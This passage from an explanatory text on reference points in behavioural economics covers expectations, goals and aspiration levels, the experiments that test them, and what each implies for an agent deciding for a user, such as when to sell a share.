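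Kőszegi and Rabin use the whole distribution, $26 or $15, as the reference point. With linear gain-loss utility, this doesn't change the value of a prospect with two outcomes, so Bell's reference point also gives 17.06 for holding. It does change how the person who expected $0 or $100 values receiving $50, which is neutral compared with the average but on balance a disappointment compared with the whole distribution. Kőszegi and Rabin cite a 2004 study by Jeff Larsen and colleagues in which people who received $5 from a lottery that could have paid $9 reported both positive and negative feelings, which fits a comparison with several amounts better than with one.

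The theories also differ on when the reference point forms. In the disappointment theories, it always adjusts to the choice, as in a choice-acclimating equilibrium. The user who owns the share therefore sells under all three, whatever the agent had announced. Kőszegi and Rabin's model differs when a choice takes someone by surprise, because the old expectation is still the reference point.

Sugden's later theory (2003) compares outcomes state by state. The owner of the share would compare their outcome with what the reference option would have paid after the same price movement. The do-nothing baseline in the earlier share example works this way.

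### Effort for an uncertain payment

Researchers can rarely observe what people expect, so the cleanest tests create the expectation in a laboratory. Abeler, Falk and colleagues (2011), in *Reference Points and Effort Provision*, had students at the University of Bonn count the zeros in tables of 150 digits. Each correctly counted table added 20 cents to an account, and the students could stop whenever they liked within an hour. Before starting, each student chose one of two sealed envelopes. One envelope entitled the student to the money in the account, and the other to a fixed payment. The fixed payment was €3 for 60 students and €7 for another 60.

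A student who cares only about money and effort should ignore the fixed payment, since working longer doesn't change it. The status quo is the same in both groups, so it can't explain a difference between them either. But a student who measures from expectations can avoid disappointment by stopping when the account equals the fixed payment, because both envelopes then pay the same. With η = 1 and λ = 2.25, another table is worth 16.25 cents to a student below the fixed payment and 3.75 cents to one above it. Without gain-loss utility, it would be worth 10 cents in either case.

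The students offered €3 stopped at €7.37 on average, and those offered €7 stopped at €9.22. The difference of €1.85 has a standard error of €0.92, so it is only just significant. The clustering of stopping points at the offered amounts is more informative. In the €3 group, 15.0% stopped at exactly €3, compared with 1.7% of the €7 group. In the €7 group, 16.7% stopped at exactly €7, compared with 3.3% of the €3 group.

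Abeler and colleagues checked whether the students had stopped at a number just because it appeared in the instructions. When the envelopes read "5 euros plus acquired earnings" and "8 euros", stopping at €3 still made them equal, although nobody had mentioned €3, and 13.3% stopped there. When the envelopes offered the earnings either with or without an extra €3, stopping at €3 no longer prevented disappointment, and only 3.3% stopped there. Students who were more loss averse in a separate set of lottery choices also stopped closer to the fixed payment.

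The result has held up less well since then. Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment with a substantially larger sample for a 2016 replication project and found only a weak effect. In *The Limits of Expectations-Based Reference Dependence*, Gneezy, Goette and colleagues (2017) replaced the fixed payment with a lottery, which let them vary expectations in more ways. The theory predicts that effort moves steadily in one direction as expectations change, but they found substantial reversals. The original experiment remains good evidence that people avoid a foreseeable disappointment when a simple stopping point lets them, but an agent can't infer from it that higher expectations generally make people work more.

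### Exchange and valuation

The model also predicts that people will pay more for something they had a good chance of getting. Kőszegi and Rabin call this the attachment effect. For an item with consumption value V that a person expected to receive free with probability q, the most that the person will pay is

V × (1 + η + qη(λ − 1)) / (1 + ηλ)

With η = 1 and λ = 2.25, someone who values an item at $100 would pay $65.38 after a 10% chance of winning it and $88.46 after a 70% chance.

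In their 2011 paper *Expectations as Endowments*, Keith Ericson and Andreas Fuster found evidence that expectations act as reference points. In one experiment, they gave people an item and varied the probability that they could trade it. People with a lower chance of being able to trade were more likely to keep the item when given the choice. In a second experiment, they gave people either a high or a low chance of getting an item and asked how much money they would accept instead. People with the high chance valued the item 20–30% more.

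Heffetz and List (2014), in *Is the Endowment Effect an Expectations Effect?*, separated expectations from the act of assigning a good to someone. According to a reader's notes, *heffetz and list 2014 on reference* (2015), a coin flip assigned each subject a mug or a pen, and subjects in the strong-expectations condition then learned that they had a 99% chance of having to keep it. Heffetz and List verified their subjects' beliefs. Assignment could affect choices, but expectations did not play a large role. *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?*, an earlier version of the paper, reports two experiments that treated the mug and the pen alike except in the probability of owning them. Neither reproduced any of the endowment effect.

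In *Randomizing Endowments* (2014), owners were sometimes forced to exchange their goods. If expectations set the reference point, owners should be more willing to trade a good when a forced exchange is more likely, because they have less reason to expect to keep it. At high enough probabilities, the endowment effect could disappear or even reverse. The results "uniformly reject" these predictions.

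One possible reason for the failures is that some people are loss averse while others feel gains more strongly than losses. The attachment effect is proportional to λ − 1, so it reverses for the second group. With λ = 0.5, the person who values an item at $100 would pay $130 after a 10% chance of winning it and only $110 after a 70% chance. Averaging over both groups can hide an effect present in each. Goette, Graeber and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneity of Gain-Loss Attitudes and Expectations-Based Reference Points*, regard this as a central flaw in earlier tests. An agent that relies on a finding about the average person may therefore get the direction of the effect wrong for a particular user.

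Smith (2018), in *Lagged Beliefs and Reference-Dependent Utility*, tested whether people's earlier expectations still affect how they value an item once they know the outcome. He gave 65 students at the University of Arizona bags of ten marbles, with either one or seven blue ones, and students who drew a blue marble won a water bottle. He waited until he had handed out the prizes to announce that losers could buy a bottle and winners could sell theirs. Losers would pay $4.12 on average if they had had a 10% chance of winning and $4.22 if they had had a 70% chance. Owning the bottle mattered far more, with winners valuing it at about $3.00 more than losers did after controlling for the original odds.

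Smith calculates that, with η = 1 and λ = 3, the 70% group should have paid about 55% more than the 10% group, or roughly $2.25. But only 29 of the 65 students were buyers. In his regression on all 65, the better odds raised valuations by $0.21, with a standard error of $1.19, so a true effect of $2.25 is within the margin of error. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that ownership affects valuations, but only weak evidence that lapsed expectations have no effect.

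Evidence from outside the laboratory is more favourable, although researchers have to infer what people expected. Smith lists Alexandre Mas's 2006 finding that police performance declined when pay arbitration went worse than expected, and David Card and Gordon Dahl's 2011 finding that domestic violence rose after unexpected losses by professional football teams. Kőszegi and Rabin cite the television game *Deal or No Deal*, in which contestants who had just received bad news turned down better offers from the bank. Together, these findings make expectations a plausible influence on r but an unreliable default. Only about a fifth of subjects in Baillon and colleagues' experiment fitted an expectation-based rule.

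### Which expectation counts

The model's reference point is what the person believed between first focusing on the decision and shortly before the outcome, and those beliefs can change a great deal in that time. Suppose the owner of the share expected in January to sell it for $28, but by last week expected $20. If the agent holds the share, its price will still move to $26 or $15. Measured from January's expectation, selling has a value of 2.00 and holding 3.63, so the agent should hold. Measured from last week's, selling has a value of 20 and holding 17.88, so it should sell.

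Kőszegi and Rabin assume that preferences lag behind beliefs. Someone who learns five minutes beforehand that a long-expected $100 isn't coming will believe the news at once, but will still feel the loss five minutes later. They don't specify how long the lag lasts, which they acknowledge is a weakness of the theory. They also assume that the reference point depends on when a person began to think about the decision. A shopper who has considered buying shoes for weeks uses the range of prices they thought possible as the reference point, while one who first thinks of it in front of the shop window uses the price on display.

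Smith's null result is consistent with reference points adjusting either slowly or quickly. The students may have had too little time with their marbles for the odds to become a reference point, or they may have dropped the old odds as soon as they saw the draw. Michal Strahilevitz and George Loewenstein found in 1998 that longer ownership strengthens the endowment effect, which supports slow adjustment. But in David Gill and Victoria Prowse's 2012 experiment on competitive work, reference points adjusted rapidly to a subject's own effort and to a rival's.

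Even with the right date, an agent may not know what the user believed. The model assumes rational expectations, meaning that people correctly predict both their circumstances and their own behaviour. If so, an agent could work out r from the true probabilities. Evidence from financial analysts, whom Meier, Flepp and Franck (2025) have also used to study expectations as reference points, gives reason for doubt. *Are Expectations Misled by Chance?* compares analysts whose earnings forecasts companies barely met with analysts whose forecasts companies barely missed. Little but luck separates the two groups, yet the first group became more optimistic and made significantly worse forecasts in the next quarter. If professionals revise their expectations on such weak evidence, an agent shouldn't assume that an ordinary user's expectations match the true probabilities.

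### Adding probability weighting

Kőszegi and Rabin leave probabilities unweighted for simplicity, and accept that this will make some predictions wrong, especially about insurance against unlikely losses. They discuss data on homeowners who could buy insurance with a $1,000 deductible (the part of a claim that the owner pays) for about $600 a year, or with a $500 deductible for about $700. The chance of a claim was 5%, so the extra $100 saved only $25 on average, but most homeowners chose the lower deductible.

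Loss aversion relative to expectations does not explain this choice with η = 1 and λ = 2.25. Homeowners commit to insurance well in advance, so the relevant value is U(F | F), which is −709 for the $1,000 deductible and −755 for the $500 one. Probability weighting might explain it, because Tversky and Kahneman's curve for losses gives a 5% chance a weight of about 11%. But CPT weights gains and losses measured from a single r, and with a stochastic reference point the same outcome can be both a gain and a loss.

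An agent can weight probabilities in at least two ways. It can take each possible reference amount in turn, weight the probabilities of the gains and losses measured from it, and average the results. Or it can list every pairing of an outcome with a reference amount, treat all the resulting gains and losses as one prospect, and weight the probabilities in that prospect. The table shows the results of both methods, using Tversky and Kahneman's weighting curves for gain-loss utility and unweighted probabilities for consumption utility.

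| Treatment of probabilities | $1,000 deductible | $500 deductible | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | −709 | −755 | $1,000 |
| Weighting for each reference amount, then averaging | −849 | −824 | $500 |
| Weighting all pairings together | −765 | −782 | $1,000 |

Applying the probability weights separately for each reference amount reproduces what most homeowners did, but applying them to all the pairings of outcomes and reference amounts together does not, because it also gives too much weight to the unlikely pleasant surprise of expecting a claim and not having one. Both methods use the same η, λ and weighting curves, so an agent could estimate all of these correctly and still buy the wrong policy by using the wrong method.

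Researchers continue to combine the two theories. De Giorgi, Kachel and Leitner (2026), in *Reference Points Driven Investors' Demand, Disposition Effect and Momentum in Stock Returns*, model investors with CPT preferences and a stochastic reference point that changes over time. A simpler approach is to follow Bell and use the average expected outcome as a single r, so that CPT's weighting applies unchanged. For prospects with two outcomes, such as these insurance policies, this gives the same values as applying the weighting at each reference amount and averaging the results.

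## Goals and aspirations as reference points

An aspiration level is an outcome that a user aims for, whether or not they expect to reach it. The owner of the $20 share may aim to sell it for $25 while thinking that a fall to $15 is just as likely. Unlike an expectation, a goal isn't wrong just because it isn't met. A goal also influences behaviour more than a wish does. The owner might like the share to reach $100 but never consider that price when deciding whether to sell. A goal is less strict than a minimum requirement, since someone who aims for $25 can accept $20.

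Goals and expectations can be far apart. *Reference-Dependent Preferences* (Allen, Dechow et al., 2014) cites a survey of runners at 15 major US marathons, in which 86.3% of runners had a time goal. Only 25.5% ran faster than their goal. If the goals had been realistic forecasts, about half the runners should have beaten them.

The psychologist Lola Lopes (1986), in *Between Hope and Fear*, traces aspiration levels to what seems reasonable to hope for, the other options on offer, and outside demands. The loss that one of her subjects was willing to aim for changed with the alternatives. The subject chose a lottery that could lose up to $130 because the alternative could lose $439. But when the choice was between a sure loss of $100 and the lottery that could lose $439, the same subject took the lottery, explaining that "a $100 loss up front is too hard for me to swallow".

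### A goal as an ordinary reference point

Chip Heath, Richard Larrick and George Wu argued in *Goals as Reference Points* (1999) that a goal works like any other reference point in prospect theory, with loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity around it.

Collins reproduces one of their vignettes in *Reference dependence*. Sally and Trish usually do 25 sit-ups. Sally sets a goal of 31 and Trish a goal of 39, and both stop, very tired, after 35. Measured from their usual 25, both have gained 10. Measured from their goals, Sally is 4 ahead and Trish is 4 behind. With Tversky and Kahneman's α and λ, the value of Sally's result is 3.39 and the value of Trish's is −7.62, so Sally should feel pleased and Trish disappointed.

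The goals also affect how much each woman would gain from carrying on. A 36th sit-up would add 0.73 in value for Sally and 1.70 for Trish. It would add even more for someone just short of a goal, because the value curve is steepest there. FORRT's *Goals as Reference Points*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, lists a 2024 replication by Au and Feldman as successful. They found strong support for the prediction that people are more willing to make an effort when a goal is close.

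In the original share example, the price moves to $25 or $15. If the user aims for $25, then r = $25 and holding is better than selling (−8.53 against −9.27). Selling guarantees a $5 loss relative to that goal, while holding gives an even chance of avoiding any loss.

### A goal as a threshold

Lopes gives goals a different role. In what became known as security-potential/aspiration theory, a choice depends on both a person's lasting disposition to look mainly at the worst outcomes (security) or the best ones (potential), and the probability of reaching their current aspiration level. Missing that level by $1 counts as a failure just as missing it by $10 does.

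She illustrates the theory with lotteries of 100 tickets that pay about $100 on average. In the "short shot", 31 tickets pay the top prize of $130 and only one pays nothing. In the "long shot", 31 tickets pay nothing, 22 pay $49, and one pays $439. A cautious person who wants at least $50 should take the short shot, which is safer and more likely to pay that much.

If every prize becomes a loss, the same person might aim to lose no more than $50. The short shot is still safer, because it cannot lose more than $130. But the long shot has a 53% chance of keeping the loss to $50 or less, much higher than the short shot's, so security and aspiration now conflict. Lopes multiplies a score for security by the probability of reaching the aspiration level, so an option that does badly on either gets a low overall score. Prospect theory uses the curvature of the value function to explain why people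 take more risks with losses, whereas Lopes's theory explains it by the conflict between security and aspiration.

A formula by Peter Fishburn helps to relate the two accounts. Payne, Laughhunn and Crum (1980), in *Translation of Gambles and Aspiration Level Effects in Risky Choice Behavior*, describe his measure of the risk of missing a target t:

Risk = ∫ (t − x)^α dF(x), taken over outcomes x below t

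F is the probability distribution of outcomes. At α = 0, every shortfall counts the same, and the risk is the probability of missing the target. At α = 0.88, the formula gives the average loss under Tversky and Kahneman's value function, before multiplying by λ. For the share with a target of $25, the risk at α = 0 is 0.5 for holding and 1 for selling. At α = 1 it is 5 for both, and at α = 2 it is 50 for holding and 25 for selling. A user who minds large shortfalls much more than small ones should therefore sell, even with a goal of $25. Payne and colleagues cite estimates of α for business managers, most of them below 1.

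The next table compares the two accounts for other goals. The threshold column is for a user who considers only the probability of reaching the goal and takes the safer act when the probabilities are equal.

| User's goal | Chance of reaching it by holding | Chance of reaching it by selling | Better act if the goal is an ordinary r | Better act if the goal is a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $15 | 100% | 100% | Sell | Sell |
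| Above $15, up to $20 | 50% | 100% | Sell | Sell |
| Above $20, up to about $23.32 | 50% | 0% | Sell | Hold |
| Above $23.32, up to $25 | 50% | 0% | Hold | Hold |
| Above $25 | 0% | 0% | Hold | Sell |

If the goal is $22, a user with an ordinary reference point sells, because loss aversion makes a possible $7 shortfall matter more than a possible $3 gain. A user with a threshold holds, because selling is certain to fall short of the goal. If the goal is $30, neither selling nor holding can reach it, so the user with a threshold has no reason to take a risk. The user with an ordinary reference point still has a reason to, because each further dollar of loss hurts less than the one before. An agent that knows the user's exact goal can therefore choose wrongly if it is mistaken about whether the goal is a threshold or an ordinary reference point.

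### Evidence from lotteries and managers

Lopes asked people which of two lotteries was riskier, one called the short shot or one that guaranteed at least $70. They split about evenly. When she asked which would be riskier to buy for $100, nearly everyone said the one with the guarantee, which had a good chance of paying well under $100. The lotteries hadn't changed between the two questions, so the new benchmark of $100 probably changed people's answers.

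Schneider's *Risk Preference and Aspiration Level* used cash prizes to vary the target. In one condition, everyone who averaged at least $80 on three of their preferred lotteries won $2. In another, only the two highest totals won anything, $15 and $5. Slightly more than half of the 89 subjects became more cautious under the easy target and sought risk under the hard one, while the others did not respond. The cash depended on reaching the target, so taking risks was a sensible way to win the larger prizes. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about purely personal goals. Because many subjects did not respond, one rule may not suit every user.

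Businesses often define risk by a target. Payne and colleagues quote an executive from an earlier survey: "Risk is the prospect of not meeting the target rate of return." To test how such a benchmark affects choices, they used pairs of three-outcome gambles with equal averages. Adding the same amount to every outcome put one gamble's outcomes all above zero but left the other with a possible loss. Subtracting that amount put the first gamble's outcomes all below zero but left the other with a possible gain.

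One experiment tested 84 managers from European firms, about half of them vice presidents or above. The amounts were in units of $100,000, and the instructions set a return of zero as the standard for judging their decisions. The managers chose the gamble with the wider range of outcomes 35% of the time when only that gamble could lose money, and 66% of the time when only that gamble could gain money. Among 30 students, the shares were 23% and 67%. The students' choices hardly reversed for pairs of gambles where shifting the amounts did not create this difference between the two gambles.

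Adding a constant changes neither the variance of a gamble nor the difference between two averages, so someone who weighs only average and variance would never switch. A person who is risk averse at every level of money would not switch in these pairs either, and only 24% of 660 pairs of responses across the three experiments fitted that description. Payne and colleagues suggest that people first check whether an option is certain to reach or certain to miss the target, and weigh amounts against probabilities only if this check doesn't decide the choice. That is close to the threshold account, but an ordinary reference point at zero also predicts the main reversal. Zero was both the managers' target and the status quo, so the experiment shows that a benchmark affects choices but doesn't separate the effect of a goal from that of the current position.

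### Marathon times

Goals are easier to separate from current positions in marathons, because many runners aim for a round number. In the survey of runners with time goals, 27.8% had chosen a whole hour, 49.4% a multiple of 30 minutes, and 70.5% a multiple of 10 minutes. Allen and colleagues analysed 9,524,071 finishing times and found that 51.4% more runners finished in the minute before three hours than in the minute after. The excess was 21.7% at three and a half hours and 29.6% at four hours. If runners cared only about being faster, the distribution should be smooth.

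Prize money can't explain the bunching, since only 40 of the 39,122 finishers at the 2013 Chicago Marathon won prizes. Allen and colleagues also ruled out Boston Marathon qualifying times and the influence of pacesetters as the main cause. Paying too much attention to the first digits of a time doesn't explain it either, because then 3:20 and 3:40 should attract as many runners as 3:30, and they attract fewer. The researchers also tested whether a runner's previous time in the same marathon served as a reference point, and found very little bunching around it.

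Part of the bunching comes from pacing throughout the race, and part from effort in the last 2.195 kilometres. Runners on course to finish just ahead of a round number were more likely to speed up and less likely to slow down. Some who could no longer reach their original goal aimed for a slower round number instead.

Both accounts of goals predict bunching. If the goal is an ordinary reference point, each second of improvement matters more until the runner reaches it, so more runners find the extra effort worthwhile up to that point. If the goal is a threshold, satisfaction jumps when the runner reaches it. Allen and colleagues reproduced the pattern with either a kink or a jump, combined with diminishing sensitivity. They cite a separate study of runners' satisfaction by Alex Markle and colleagues, which found loss aversion, diminishing sensitivity and a jump at the goal, so goals may work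 in both ways. The finishing times are strong evidence that goals affect effort, but they do not show how much risk a runner would want someone else to take to reach one.

### Several reference points at once

A user with a goal also has a status quo and may have a minimum requirement. X. T. Wang and Joseph Johnson's tri-reference-point theory, published in 2012, uses all three as reference points. It divides outcomes into failure (below the minimum), loss (between the minimum and the status quo), gain (between the status quo and the goal) and success (at or above the goal). In this theory, crossing the minimum affects value the most, followed by crossing the goal and then the status quo.

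Suppose the owner of the $20 share needs at least $18 and aims for $25. Holding the share is equally likely to end in success or failure, and failure weighs more, so the agent should sell. If the owner needs only $14, a price of $15 is an ordinary loss, not a failure. The chance of success now outweighs the chance of that loss, so the agent should hold. With a single reference point, the agent would sell in both cases if the point were $20 and hold in both if it were $25.

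Payne and colleagues likewise expect the possibility of a "ruinous loss" to limit the risks people take when they are below a target. When one gamble's worst outcome would be close to ruinous, people may choose the option with the smaller maximum loss, even if it has no chance of reaching the target.

Users can also have several goals at once. *Multiple Goals as Reference Points* reports four studies of people with one academic goal and one fitness goal. Loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity held for each goal, but succeeding at one and failing at the other felt worse than the sum of the two separate feelings. An agent that scores each goal separately and adds the scores will overrate such mixed results.

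Mellers and Yin use a single reference point, the sure option, to explain differences between people. In their theory, people who feel good about the sure option tend to be loss averse, while those who feel bad about it tend to be gain seeking, meaning that an improvement affects them more than an equal deterioration.

In one study, 776 participants chose between a certain job and a risky one that could turn out better or worse by the same amount. Among those who felt good about the certain job, 84% were loss averse and 80% chose it. Among those who felt bad about it, 77% were gain seeking and 44% took the risky job. In another study, 1,200 participants considered gambles with an even chance of winning or losing the same amount, from $5 to $500. Of those who felt good about refusing the gamble, 80% refused, compared with 36% of those who felt bad about refusing.

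The rating scale probably accounts for part of the link with loss aversion. Participants rated their feelings from −5 to 5, so someone who gave the sure job a 3 could rate a better job only 2 points higher but a worse one up to 8 points lower. The scale doesn't limit participants' choices in this way, though people tend to choose options they like. If Mellers and Yin are right, a goal can affect a decision without being the reference point. An owner who hoped for $25 may use the sure $20 as the reference point but gamble because they dislike it.

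### A target in an instruction

Suppose a user tells the agent, "Get me $25 for this share." The number may be a reference point, a minimum, a hope, or an opening price for bargaining. It may also be rounded, as most runners' goals are. If the user would be satisfied with $23, an agent that sets the reference point r at $25 will hold the share when it should sell.

People also set targets to influence their own behaviour. Young (2024), in *Expectations or rational expectations?*, models a person as a planner and a doer who disagree about how hard to work. The planner sets a goal so that the doer will work harder to avoid falling short. A user who is used to setting such goals may give the agent one too, even though the agent doesn't need motivation. The target then carries little information about how the user would feel about $20.

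Treating the target as r makes the agent take risks whenever it is below the target. With r = $25, the agent would give up a sure $20 for a gamble between $25 and $15 if the chance of $25 were above about 46%. At that chance, the gamble is worth only $19.57 on average. If the agent treats $25 as a pure threshold, it will give up the sure $20 for any chance of $25, even a gamble with a 1% chance of $25 and a 99% chance of $15, which is worth $15.10 on average.

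The agent can also take larger risks after a loss. Suppose it holds and the share falls to $15. It can now sell, or exchange the share for a riskier one that will be worth $25 or $5 with equal probability. With r still at $25, selling has a value of −17.07 and the exchange −15.71, so the agent chooses the exchange. Over both steps, it has a 75% chance of reaching the target and a 25% chance of leaving the user with $5. A user whose reference point was $20 all along would have sold at the start. Even after the fall to $15, this user would prefer selling (−9.27) to the exchange (−10.13). If the agent were judged by how often it met its target, it would look successful until the $5 outcome occurred.

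An agent still has good reasons to respect a user's target. The user may know something the agent doesn't, such as that a $25 payment is due tomorrow and a partial payment would be worthless. A poor gamble may then be the right decision. Lopes describes a board game in which players tended to prefer riskier moves when in a bad position near the end of a round. A risky move gives them a better chance of winning if the safe move can no longer win.

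A target can also protect users from their own impatience. In *Goal Setting as a Self-Regulation Mechanism*, Suvorov and van de Ven (2008) model people who give too much weight to the present, and show how the prospect of falling short of a goal can keep them to a plan. Hsiaw (2014) similarly finds that a goal can make people who tend to stop projects too early wait longer when waiting might bring a better result, though sometimes they wait longer than is best. People without this tendency are worse off if they measure results against a goal. A user who knows they always sell too soon may have chosen $25 to stop themselves, and an agent that sold at $20 would make the mistake the target was meant to prevent.

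An agent can pursue a target without using it as the reference point r. For example, it can look for a buyer at $25, or choose the act more likely to reach $25 when two acts are otherwise about equally good. It needs evidence that the user wants the tradeoff before it accepts a lower average outcome or a larger possible loss to reach the target.

The agent should be even more careful about setting targets of its own. In *Performance Incentives in Education*, Campos-Mercade, Thiemann and Wengström (2025) offered university students money for achieving particular course grades. The incentives lowered performance, especially among low-ability students with high assigned goals. Survey data suggest that the mismatch between goals and abilities had distorted the students' reference points and expectations. Letting students choose their own goals reduced the harm but did not remove it.

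## Which reference points people use

An agent that doesn't know which rule determines a user's reference point can start from how common each rule is. Most experiments can't show this because they compare one rule with a single alternative, but Baillon and colleagues tested six rules on the same people.

### Six rules and seventy choices

The participants were 139 students and employees of the Technical University of Moldova, with an average age of 22. Each made 70 choices between two prospects with up to four possible outcomes. Each then had a one-in-three chance of playing one of these choices, drawn at random, for real money. Those who played won 330 lei on average, more than half the average weekly wage in Moldova, and two won about a full week's wage.

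Four of the rules are the status quo, the security level (MaxMin), the expected value of each option, and the prospect itself, where an option's whole distribution is the reference point. MinMax, a bolder counterpart of MaxMin, sets r at the lowest of the options' best outcomes. The remaining rule sets r at the most likely payoff in the choice.

The rules can give very different values of r. In one of the choices, the first option paid 223 lei (probability 0.45) or 416 (0.55), and the second paid 159 (0.05), 287 (0.70) or 544 (0.25). The reference point is 0 under the status quo, 223 under MaxMin, 287 under the most likely payoff and 416 under MinMax. The expected-value rule gives 329 for the first option and 345 for the second.

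To compare the rules fairly, Baillon and colleagues put each of them into the same formula:

Value of F = average payoff of F + average CPT value of F over its possible reference amounts

Only the prospect itself has more than one reference amount to average over. A second formula allows for inconsistent choices:

Probability of choosing F over G = 1 / (1 + exp(ξ × (value of G − value of F)))

If ξ is zero, the person chooses at random. The larger ξ is, the more reliably the person picks the option with the higher value.

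Baillon and colleagues had only seventy noisy choices from each person to estimate that person's rule, λ, curvature, probability weighting and ξ, so they used a Bayesian hierarchical model, which estimates everyone's parameters together. It assumes that each person's parameters come from a common population distribution, and that each person's rule is drawn according to the share of the population using each rule. This moves the estimates for someone with erratic answers toward the group average. The model also gives the probability that each person uses each rule. One participant, for example, had about a 60% probability of using the prospect itself and 25% of using MinMax.

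By median estimate, 30% of people used the status quo as their reference point, 30% the security level, 20% the prospect itself, 10% MinMax, 6% expected value and 1% the most likely payoff. The three largest shares each have a standard deviation of six percentage points, so their order is uncertain. For 107 of the 139 people, a single rule had at least a 50% probability of being the one they used.

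### Loss aversion under different rules

Among those 107 people, the median estimated loss aversion (λ) was 2.24 for the security level, 2.23 for the prospect itself, 2.44 for expected value and only 0.50 for MinMax. People in the MinMax group measured gains and losses from a high amount but gave gains twice the weight of losses. The lowest and highest medians come from few people, about ten for MinMax and two for expected value.

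The status quo group had a median λ of 1.51, but we can learn little about their loss aversion from it. Every payoff was positive, so someone who measures from the status quo never faces a loss, and λ has no effect on their choices. The estimate reflects the remaining probability that these people used some other rule.

An agent that assumes the wrong r will also misjudge λ. Suppose the owner of the $20 share measures from $20 and has λ = 2.25. The agent keeps the lower price at $15 and asks what upper price would make holding as good as selling. Without probability weighting, the owner's answer is $32.57. If the agent believes that r is $22, it will infer from this answer that λ = 4.28. If it believes that r is $25, no positive λ is consistent with the answer. If it believes that r is $15, it can't infer λ from the answer, because all the outcomes are gains.

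The error then carries over to other decisions. With λ = 2.25, a user whose reference point is the status quo accepts a 50-50 bet that could lose $10 if it could win at least about $25. An agent using λ = 4.28 would require about $52. The agent therefore has to estimate λ and the reference-point rule together, because it can't safely combine a λ estimated under one rule with the reference point from another.

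### Limits of the experiment

Earlier studies examined choices with a sure option, but this evidence for the security level covers other choices too, since only 8 of the 70 included a sure option. However, every outcome had a probability of at least 5%, and Baillon and colleagues doubt whether the rule would do as well if the worst outcome were very unlikely.

The status quo share may include people who have no reference point. Of the 43 people whom the model assigned to the status quo, 12 showed no probability weighting. Because their reference point was also fixed, ordinary expected utility describes these 12 equally well.

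The estimated share of participants who use the prospect itself as their reference point depends on how the model treats probabilities. When Baillon and colleagues removed probability weighting from the two expectation-based rules but kept it for the others, that share fell from 20% to 10%, and the share using MaxMin rose to 44%. Across their alternative versions of the model, the status quo and MaxMin together still accounted for 60–75% of participants.

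The experiment did not cover rules based on goals or earlier outcomes. It also left out Kőszegi and Rabin's preferred personal equilibrium, because the general model can't estimate a rule in which the reference point and the preferred option depend on each other.

Baillon and colleagues checked for missing rules by fitting their model to 69 choices and predicting the seventieth, repeating this for every choice. About 70% of the predictions were correct. Participants who faced the same choice twice gave the same answer 68.7% of the time, so the researchers attributed the remaining errors to noise. But someone who picks their preferred option 81% of the time will repeat an answer about 69% of the time, and a model that captured their preferences perfectly would predict 81% of their choices. Participants may therefore have used rules other than the six in the model.

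### A second analysis of the same choices

In *How Many Mechanisms?*, Seror (2026) reanalysed the data by fitting a similar model to each person separately and choosing the best rule for each with a criterion that penalises extra parameters. The expectation-based rules did better than in the original analysis, and the status quo did worse.

| Rule | Original estimate, all 139 people | Original estimate, 107 clearly classified people | Separate fits, all 139 people |
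|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 30% | 40% | 17% |
| Security level (MaxMin) | 30% | 31% | 22% |
| Prospect itself | 20% | 18% | 26% |
| MinMax | 10% | 9% | 12% |
| Expected value | 6% | 2% | 14% |
| Most likely payoff | 1% | 0% | 11% |

The same three rules are most common in both analyses, but in a different order. Fitting each person separately gives noisier results because one person's choices can't help interpret another's. This noise probably explains part of the increase for the less common rules. The hierarchical model has the opposite weakness, since it pulls people with unclear choices toward the common rules.

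Seror also tested the model with individual reference points using an index of how far a few simple rules of thumb, such as choosing the option with the better worst outcome, can account for all of a person's choices. Seror simulated 100 sets of choices from each person's fitted model and rejected the model if the index was unusually high for the real choices compared with the simulated ones.

At the 5% level, the test rejected the model for two participants (1.4%) and an ordinary CPT model for 14%. Individual reference points therefore help describe these choices, but the test does not confirm which rule each person used. It covers only one feature of the data, and its power is limited with 70 choices per person.

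Other researchers have estimated each person's reference point as an amount instead of a rule. Kettlewell, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *The Gender Reference Point Gap*, treat a person's attitude to risk as a result of their reference point. Levy (2024) describes such estimates for a sample of 579 people that resembles the US population in several respects. An agent could use an estimated amount in similar choices, but it needs a rule to work out how r changes when the options do.

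### Other people's earnings and announced expectations

People may also compare their results with what others receive. *Reference Point Heterogeneity* (Terzi, Koedijk and colleagues, 2016) tested this with 163 students at Tilburg University. In each of 60 rounds, the students were shown a lottery with an even chance of a prize or nothing, and chose between it and each of eight sure amounts.

When they registered, the students learned that experiments at the laboratory paid €12 on average. The experimenters also told each student how much they expected that student to earn. Students in the earlier sessions also saw the average earnings of previous participants, while those in the later sessions saw how much the experimenters expected the others in the room to earn. Terzi and colleagues counted an amount as a reference point if a student became more likely to take the sure payment once that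 payment exceeded the amount.

Counting those who also used another amount, 52% of students in the earlier sessions and 71% in the later ones used the laboratory average as a reference point. The experimenters' expectation for the individual student was a reference point for 25% in the earlier sessions and 11% in the later ones. Previous participants' earnings mattered to 42% of the students who saw them, but nobody used the forecast for the others in the room. Other people's outcomes can therefore influence r, though their actual earnings mattered more here than their expected earnings.

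The €12 average is hard to classify because it describes what other people earned but is also what a student could have expected when signing up. *Reference Point Formation*, a working paper by the same four researchers (Koedijk, Noussair and colleagues), uses a different list of candidates. It reports the status quo as the most common reference point, followed by the experimenter's stated expectation and then peers' expected earnings. The order depends partly on which candidates researchers include and what they call them.

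The method may also detect reference points that people don't use. Terzi and colleagues report that 38% of students valued nearly every lottery at a fixed percentage of its average payoff, which requires no reference point. Yet their test left only 18% of students without a reference point in the earlier sessions and 27% in the later ones, so it must have assigned one to some of the 38%. The test also checked each amount separately, so a student who responded to one amount could appear to respond to another close to it.

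Whether people use a number as a reference point also depends on whether they notice it. *Varying reference-point salience* (Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, 2025) reports a natural experiment among professionals in which a relevant reference point was sometimes prominent and sometimes obscured. Professionals with positive expectations outperformed those with negative ones only when the reference point was prominent. An agent that displays an average return or a forecast may therefore give the user a reference point they would not otherwise have used.

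### Expectations in work and exchange

Baillon and colleagues found little evidence that people use their expectations as a reference point when choosing between lotteries. The evidence is stronger for work and exchange. In *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026) studied 1,524 people across two experiments, measuring each person's attitude to gains and losses before testing the effect of expectations. About a quarter were gain-seeking (λ below 1), meaning they gave gains more weight than losses of the same size.

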